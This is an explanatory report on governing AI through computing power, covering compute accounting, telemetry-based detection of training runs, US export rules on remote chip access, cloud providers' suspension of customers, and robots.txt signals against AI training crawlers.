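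A cloud company is much better placed to recognise a training run than an electricity supplier or a foreign intelligence agency. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but that alone does not show that a building is an AI data centre. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network.

### Counting the computation

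Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The simplest version needs little more than an invoice:

computation = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, a figure that Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, take from Meta's own report. Take about 16,400 chips, each with a rated peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and suppose that they run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds:

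16,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The rule based on parameters and training tokens gave 3.8 × 10^25 for the same model. The match shows that a provider can work out the size of a run without the parameter and token counts that many developers keep secret. It does not confirm either figure, because the 70 days came from the parameter and token rule.

The result is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and about two fifths of the Californian threshold of 10^26. Utilisation is the only number missing from the invoice, but the provider hardly needs it here. Even at 100% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the Californian threshold. To stay below the European threshold, they would have had to average less than about 10% of their peak speed for ten weeks, which would have wasted much of the rental fee.

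This conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a customer who used the 8-bit format could have performed nearly 2 × 10^26 operations. The calculation also doesn't show how the customer divided up the total. One training run of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold, but ten equal runs would each fall well below it, and inference would not count toward it.

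A provider can improve the estimate by measuring utilisation, for instance with the counters built into the chips. Electricity is a tempting alternative because every operation costs energy and a meter is hard to fool, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it gives a poor estimate of the amount. Their starting point is simple:

energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

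A power meter's reading isn't enough to work out how many operations a chip has performed, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. A few operations of one kind can use as much electricity as many of another. The researchers measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure fell to about 6% under the most favourable conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Power readings are more useful for recognising the type of work.

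### Experiments in recognising training

The MIT Supercloud Dataset, published in 2022, contains technical readings from more than 3,000 AI jobs. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it could tell jobs apart across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. This early work suggested that the chips' activity reveals a good deal about the software running on them, but it did not show that a provider could tell training from inference when a customer might not want it to.

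Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested that directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine of the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Reading them does not measurably slow the customer's work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to label each 30-second stretch of readings.

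The classifier labelled 98.2% of the stretches correctly. It recognised 98.9% of those that came from training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. The researchers had disguised nearly half of the training jobs, which makes these results more impressive. They also tested the classifier on ordinary jobs from a chip model whose data they had left out. They did this for each of the nine chip models, and accuracy stayed above 99% every time. This matters because providers buy new kinds of chip every year or two and cannot wait for a new classifier each time.

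All of this depends on counter readings that nobody has altered. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed log, so whoever controls the host machine can tamper with the readings. This is a modest problem when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the cloud company usually controls the host, but it is serious when a regulator wants to monitor Google or Meta in their own data centres. The regulator would then need a sensor that the company does not control.

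Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried such a sensor that September in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. When tested on language models that were not in its training data, their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, because it was then mostly moving data rather than calculating.

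Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a method that needs no such examples. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, the inspector records the current the chip draws while doing it, and software then flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training Kimpson had mixed in with declared work on the test day, typically within three seconds.

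The false-alarm figure is harder to interpret. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was serving a model, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Harmless non-AI calculations kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The inspector must record every type of declared work, and should do so over several days. In one check, a reference made from a few minutes of recordings on a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A faulty reference can also make the monitor miss undeclared work, so Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, then testing the monitor with known training runs. These demands seem manageable for a facility that has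 promised to do only two or three things, but a public cloud would struggle to meet them because its customers change their software whenever they like.

### What a 3% false-alarm rate means in practice

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose that a provider hosts 10,000 workloads, of which 50 are training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to each workload as a whole:

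training correctly flagged: 0.989 × 50 ≈ 49

other work wrongly flagged: 0.0306 × 9,950 ≈ 304

The provider would have about 353 flagged workloads, and only about one in seven would be training. In the experiment, more than 97% of the flags were correct. The share of correct flags is lower in this example because training makes up only 0.5% of the workloads, compared with 62% of the experiment's runs.

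The example is only illustrative, because the published rates apply to 30-second stretches and a real workload lasts for hours or weeks. A provider could classify a workload more accurately by combining many stretches. Kimpson and colleagues designed a test that accumulates evidence from power readings over a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that contained no large-scale training. But combining readings helps much less if a customer's software always resembles training, because the classifier will then repeat its mistake.

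A provider could not report all 353 customers to a government. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false positive can have such consequences. Even a correct flag does not indicate wrongdoing, because the concern is a large training run that the developer should have declared and did not.

The provider can avoid most of the false alarms by first using billing records to check each workload's size. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 workloads are large enough to come near a legal threshold, and 20 of those are training. The classifier would probably catch all 20 and wrongly flag two or three of the other 80. Someone could then compare the flagged workloads with what the customers had said they were doing. Heim and colleagues suggest collecting such declarations when a customer orders a suitable cluster, checking them automatically and following up where the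 classifier is unsure. The follow-up might start with a longer look at the readings and a phone call, with a formal report only if the customer could not explain the mismatch.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. If the law leaves this choice to the cloud company, the company will probably choose a setting that misses more secret training.

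### From a few chips to a production cluster

Rahman and Tajdari's largest tests used eight chips, and the two studies that used current probes tested only one. Meta's Llama training run used two thousand times as many chips as the largest of these tests. Detection could get harder or easier at that scale. It may get easier because synchronised chips speed up and slow down together, so the swing in their total power grows in proportion to their number, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of the number. Going from one chip to 10,000 would multiply the training signal by 10,000 and the unrelated noise by about 100.

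Nobody has publicly tested this on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one because companies do not publish measurements of whole facilities. When the simulated operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only a meter that takes two readings a second, which an inspector could clamp to an incoming cable. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with a real service. They also note that the method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Some kinds of inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may have a similar cycle.

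The best evidence from a working cloud comes from network traffic. Jiang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly, but the customers would not share the details. The network switches already recorded which machine had sent data to which, when and how much. Because chips exchange data only with other chips in the same job, the researchers could group them by job using these records and a map of which chips sit in the same machine. They needed only one minute of records to sort 2,880 chips into 19 training jobs, and the internal customers who ran the jobs confirmed the result.

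This helps to solve the problem that compute accounting left open, because a provider that can see where one job ends and another begins can divide a customer's total compute among them and determine whether 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP went into one model or ten. But the platform hosts only training, and nobody on it was trying to hide anything. The study therefore shows that a provider can separate one training job from another, but not whether the same records would separate training from inference.

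Heim and colleagues give further reasons why laboratory results may not carry over. Researchers mostly run the test jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of machine, while customers use many combinations of software and machines. The traces also change as developers adopt new methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes many long answers and a program scores them before the developer updates the parameters, so much of the work in a training run is inference. The three chip-level experiments of 2026 do not appear to have included reinforcement learning, even though it has become a large part of how companies build leading models. A provider would have to retest its classifier on new methods as well as new chips.

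*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of billing records as possible today. It rates classification as ready for cooperative customers but in need of more work against those who resist it.

### Training across several sites and providers

Workloads are harder to detect when developers disguise them or spread them over several providers or sites. Developers often have innocent reasons for spreading them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to find in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

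Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, because one organisation still coordinates the work. If one provider owns all the data centres, it can combine its own records fairly easily, but if several providers own them, each sees only part of the run. A developer might use 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 passes the European threshold, but no provider could tell this from its own records.

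In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. A regulator might have no provider to question and no developer to hold responsible. So far these projects are small. By 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. A model of that size would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kryś and colleagues expect the large cloud companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement decentralised projects make.

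### Sharing information and registering chips

Providers could combine their divided records through the information sharing that Egan and Heim propose. Besides customers' names, they would need to compare chip-hours and dates, and to know who owns each customer, because two subsidiaries of one company may rent under different names. Heim and colleagues think the task is manageable because few companies have enough chips for the largest runs. But they warn that details of training runs are commercially sensitive, which is an obstacle in addition to antitrust law.

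A public authority could collect the figures instead. Each provider would report the totals for its largest customers, and the authority would add them up. No provider would learn anything about its rivals' customers. The government would learn more than it does now, but it would need only the name, chip-hours and reporting period for perhaps a few dozen customers. This seems the better arrangement, at least within one country, but the totals would omit providers abroad unless their governments agreed to exchange reports.

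Reports from providers can also be false or incomplete. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such reports work best alongside knowledge of how many chips exist and who owns them. A register of each sale and transfer of an advanced chip would supply this knowledge. If the register showed that a company owned 100,000 accelerators and its reports accounted for only 80,000, an inspector could ask what the other 20,000 were doing. The register would cover Meta as well as Amazon, because it would apply to owners whether or not they rent out their chips. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, was a step towards this. It required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s.

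Registers would also make random inspections possible. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, imagines chips that occasionally save a snapshot of what they are working on, and an inspector who later examines a random sample of the chips. Shavit proves that a developer can't escape more easily by using more chips for less time each, even though each chip is then less likely to hold a snapshot. Suppose a run leaves 100 snapshots and the inspector examines 100 chips out of 10,000. The inspector has about a 10% chance of finding a snapshot if they are all on ten chips, and about a 64% chance if they are spread over 100 chips.

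The proof assumes that the inspector can sample from every chip the developer might use. A register is meant to make this possible, but it would not include smuggled chips, and chips sold before it opened would have to be traced. The snapshots would also need secure hardware that current chips lack. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms of this general kind, and another four years to install them in enough data centres. According to the same review, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

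## Licensing, restricting and cutting off computing power

A regulator that knows who is training a model, and roughly how much computing power it takes, still needs a way to make the developer comply. Measures that rely on the developer's need for computing power range from contract clauses to government licences. American law already uses the most severe of these measures, but for national security rather than safety.

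### Four measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | What happens | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the service for certain purposes | Standard practice, on terms the provider chooses |
| Hold | The provider withholds a large cluster until the customer proves that it has complied with the law | Proposal |
| Suspension | The provider stops serving an existing customer | Common under contracts, compulsory for some customers under sanctions, a proposal for breaches of AI safety law |
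| Licence | A company needs the government's permission in advance | US law for exports of advanced chips, a proposal for training as such |

The large cloud providers' terms of service forbid illegal uses and attacks on other computers, among other things, and let the provider suspend accounts that break them. A provider could add a clause requiring customers to register large training runs, but it would also decide whether to enforce that clause, perhaps against one of its biggest customers.

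A hold is probably the most promising of the four for safety law. The provider would only have to check that the regulator had issued a certificate, much as an airline checks a visa, and would not have to judge the model. A mistaken hold would also do little harm to the public, because nobody would depend on the model yet.

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but not to order a cloud company to stop serving that developer.

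### Renting chips that a company cannot import

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by BIS, the export control office. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014. A developer in Beijing could therefore send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

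On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The licence requirement still applies to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip analysts of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips within a country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is included.

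BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

Three provisions make the rule harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** The threshold applies to the total across facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A provider can't stay below it by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.
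- **Changes of use.** Suppose a data centre buys chips to serve a bank in Singapore and later rents them to a Chinese developer. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that already served such companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions", which could leave it unable to buy its next generation of chips.

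The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt there if the required monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation beforehand (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council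 on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written.

### A threshold of about 760 chips

The rule counts an amount of computing as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest result counts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers:

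1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B300, in its fastest configuration, performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of about 60,000, so just over 200 of them together exceed the threshold.

This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 760 chips would cost about $26 million. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, they would perform:

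760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European training threshold of 10^25, and the same chips would need four years to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The American threshold is easier for providers to apply than the European and Californian ones because it measures capacity. A provider can tell from the rental contract whether a customer exceeds it, without having to classify the customer's work.

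### From the AI Diffusion Rule to its repeal

The Biden administration had tried a much broader approach in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added controls on the parameters of certain closed models. Close allies such as Japan and Germany would have had fairly free access to the chips, China and other embargoed countries would have had almost none, and most of the world would have faced quotas.

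Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a licensed purchase by an ordinary company would have counted against its host country's quota. A company that passed a security review could get a separate quota. Small orders needed no licence in many countries. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

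According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the Diffusion Rule also required some buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not pass computing power to other destinations, including by renting it out. For shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first chips shipped.

Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describes the following eighteen months as confusing, because parts of the rule had restated older guidance and companies did not know whether those parts still applied. Meanwhile, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on selling certain chips directly to China. The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

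In its 2025 rule, BIS considered 26.9 million TPP a year a low amount for a buyer in most countries, but in its 2026 rule it considers 12 million significant if the customer is Chinese. Thresholds like these depend on the customer as well as on what the chips can do, so a safety regulator should not adopt either number as a technical measure of danger.

### Effects in the first weeks

The rule had large effects before BIS could have decided many licence applications, mainly because private companies went further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers refuse to supply chips to a data centre operator if any of its capacity would go to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own earlier limit was half of the operator's chips. The rule allows rentals below its threshold, and above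 it with a licence, but a seller has little reason to risk a violation for one buyer when others are waiting.

Lenders and manufacturers have also become cautious. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis, where they work, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

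Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia within days, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That is the worst case, and the rule alone may not cause it.

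China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule's release, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) records.

Chinese developers still have several ways to obtain chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They point out that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. They also note that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. This is weaker evidence, because China records where a product was made while Taiwan records where it first went, and the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

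Nanos and colleagues also note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Export rules are hard to apply to such a facility because the chips never leave the country. Elsewhere, enforcement relies heavily on providers identifying their customers' real owners, so it has all the weaknesses of know-your-customer checks.

The chips denied to Chinese companies also remain in use. Stan reports that sellers have put thousands of B300s on the market since the rule took effect, that Asian data centres are seeking American customers, and that B300 rental prices have fallen about 7% in a month. This suits a policy aimed at China, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety policy that restricted only some developers, because others with equally poor practices could rent the same chips more cheaply.

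### What a safety or rights rule could borrow

The November rule is meant to keep embargoed countries from using American chips to develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks or spread disinformation. It therefore requires Chinese developers, but not American ones, to get a licence, regardless of their safety practices.

Parts of the design would still work for other purposes. A safety law could copy the capacity threshold, the treatment of linked data centres and the duty to reconsider when a customer changes. It could also use the supply chain in the same way, because operators of small data centres fear losing access to Nvidia's next chip, even if they may not fear a fine from a foreign government.

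A safety regulator could also approve providers in advance if they keep good records and apply holds properly, instead of examining every customer itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach in 2024, when it created a status that lets data centres that meet set conditions receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The United States has already used export controls in response to human rights abuses. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime, Hikvision and other Chinese technology companies on the Entity List for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. A similar listing could restrict chip supplies to a company that used AI for repression. But it would not compensate the victims, and it would be poorly suited to a company that buys and uses its chips inside the United States.

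The November rule is also much easier to apply than a safety law would be. A provider can look up a company's headquarters and parent companies, though owners sometimes hide them. Whether a developer tested its model adequately is a matter of judgement, so a regulator should decide it after hearing from the developer. The regulator should then send the same order to all the relevant providers so that the developer cannot move to another cloud.

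American export law offers little guidance on making that process fair. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary rules on consultation and judicial review, on the theory that security decisions need speed and secrecy. Those reasons are much weaker in a dispute over a missing safety report.

### When providers act on their own judgement

Cloud companies have cut off customers without a government order, and these cases show how little a contract protects the customer. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Amazon Web Services gave Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, one day's notice that it would suspend its hosting. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that Parler could not moderate its site effectively.

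Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach. The court did not have to decide whether one day was fair notice for moving a network with millions of users. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with a smaller host.

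Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in 2025. A review that Microsoft published in May found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. In September it disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit but continued to serve other parts of the Israeli government.

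Microsoft reached this decision using its own business records and correspondence, without reading the customer's data. This supports the case for enforcement that respects customers' confidentiality, but the first review had missed the problem, and it took journalists with inside sources to reveal it. The delay also gave the unit time to move the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre, which it did within days of the August report, according to the *Guardian*.

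Political pressure affected both decisions. Amazon acted amid public outrage and just after Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores, while Microsoft faced months of protest from its employees. Pressure does not make a decision wrong, and in Microsoft's case it helped expose a breach of the company's terms. But pressure also means a customer's chance of losing service depends partly on how much attention the customer attracts.

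Providers can also be too cautious about the law. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services in India, although Indian law did not require it to. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The chip sellers who now refuse any business with Chinese tenants are being similarly cautious.

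Mistakes can be just as disruptive. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. More than 600,000 members could not see their accounts for about a week. The fund recovered partly because it kept backups with another provider.

A law that requires compute providers to suspend AI developers should therefore include basic safeguards. The developer should get written reasons, time to respond and a quick appeal to someone other than the provider or its competitors. The order should cover only the services involved in the breach, and the provider should keep the developer's data until the appeal ends. An emergency, such as a model helping to carry out a cyberattack, may justify suspending service first, but the hearing should follow within days. Providers would also need protection from liability when they obey an order in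 good faith, because otherwise they might be sued whether they obeyed or refused.

### Cutting off training and cutting off inference

Stopping a training run usually does less harm than stopping a model that people already use. Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters during training, so a pause need not destroy the work. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, but more than 90% of that time was still productive. If a regulator stopped such a run by mistake, the developer would lose time and rent, which may be expensive, but few outsiders would notice.

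After a cutoff, a developer can resume training elsewhere if it has taken a saved copy of the model, and it can keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Once training has finished, cutting off the cluster only prevents the developer from training its next model.

Cutting off a developer's computing power for inference takes effect at once. It stops harmless requests as well as harmful ones, including those from businesses that may not know which cloud company is behind the product they use. Even a partial loss can be disruptive. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf complained that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf had to find capacity from other suppliers and restrict some users' access. Anthropic was withdrawing access to models rather than computing power, but a suspended developer's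 users would face the same problem, and they could not get a closed model from another supplier.

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Losing its foreign clusters, by contrast, would mainly delay future models. The subscription pause suggests a milder penalty than full suspension. A regulator could cap a developer's inference capacity or bar it from taking new customers, which would put pressure on the developer while existing users kept their service.

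Inference is harder to deny to a determined developer because it does not need one large cluster. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to move training to China and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. They could spread inference over many small data centres, each below 12 million TPP, although sites that automatically share the load might count as linked. More simply, a developer can publish its model's parameters so that other companies can serve the model, probably without supplying the developer with any computing power.

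## How websites signal that content may not be used for AI training

A cloud company can switch off a customer's chips, but a website owner who objects to AI training usually has to start with a request. The oldest way to make that request is robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, and search engines adopted it voluntarily. Site owners now also use it to refuse AI training, though it is poorly suited to that purpose. A standards body has been working on a better signal since January 2025, and in October 2026 four of the largest AI companies backed a signal of their own.

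### A robots.txt file, line by line

The file sits at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, where any crawler can find it. This one refuses OpenAI's training crawler and admits its search crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to gather training data. The second line bars it from the whole site, because every path begins with a slash. The next pair of lines lets OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, fetch the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name. Those crawlers may fetch anything except pages under /drafts/.

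A crawler follows only the group that names it, or the asterisk group if none does. OAI-SearchBot may therefore fetch the drafts too, unless the owner copies the last line into that crawler's group. If several rules in a group match a page, the crawler follows the one with the longest matching path. If the owner added "Allow: /drafts/press/" to the last group, unnamed crawlers could fetch the press pages but nothing else under /drafts/.

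### What the standard asks of crawlers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formalised these rules in September 2022 as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The document states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Search Engine World's *Pop quiz hotshot* summarises the main cases a crawler meets when reading a site's robots.txt file. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits until the problem clears. The crawler may keep a copy of the file, but normally for no more than 24 hours.

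The robots.txt standard does not require a crawler's operator to prove its identity, explain why it is collecting a page or later delete what it collected. Nothing technical stops a crawler from ignoring the file unless the site also blocks it, and whether ignoring the file is illegal depends on the country. The standard is also somewhat unclear about whether it covers programs that fetch a page at a user's request. Google generally does not apply robots.txt to these fetches.

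### Why rules about fetching fit AI training badly

Robots.txt governs whether a crawler fetches a page, not what anyone does with the copy. One copy can go into a search index, a historical archive and a training dataset. A site owner who lets Common Crawl copy pages to help academic researchers also makes those pages available to every AI developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive.

Google partly worked around this in 2023 with Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put in robots.txt although no crawler uses it. Google fetches pages with its ordinary search crawler, then checks the Google-Extended group to see whether it may use them for its Gemini models. The entry is a usage preference, meaning a machine-readable statement of what others may do with content, even though it appears in a file about fetching.

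Owners also have to name crawlers one by one in robots.txt, so a new crawler can copy the site until the owner hears about it. Owners can instead close the site to every crawler not named in the file, but this also shuts out small search engines and archives.

A refusal also does not remove copies already made. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, after it had trained GPT-3 and GPT-4, so website owners who refused the crawler could only affect later models.

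Whoever controls a website controls its robots.txt file, and that may not be the author of the content. A photographer who posts pictures on a social network cannot edit the network's robots.txt, and a site that copies a novel without permission can allow every crawler to read it. Liu, Luo and colleagues studied this problem in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), which included a survey of 203 professional artists. Nearly all wanted a way to deter AI crawlers, but about 60% had never heard of robots.txt. More than three quarters of the artists' websites ran on hosting platforms, most of which did not let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch to refuse AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists on Squarespace had turned it on.

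### How many sites refuse, and which crawlers comply

Restrictions spread quickly once website owners knew which crawler names to block. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets, including C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. In the year to spring 2024, new robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4. The share was much higher, at least 28%, among the most important and actively maintained sources.

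Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, more than robots.txt did, and many sites' terms did not match their robots.txt files. Crawlers cannot easily act on terms written for people, so a developer that reads only robots.txt will miss many objections. Sites also restricted some developers much more than others, and OpenAI the most, probably more because its crawler was well known than because sites thought its competitors deserved better access.

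*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. These sites listed an average of 15.5 AI crawlers each, which suggests how much upkeep the lists need. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites refused any. A developer that obeys robots.txt may therefore end up with less reliable news in its training data than one that ignores it.

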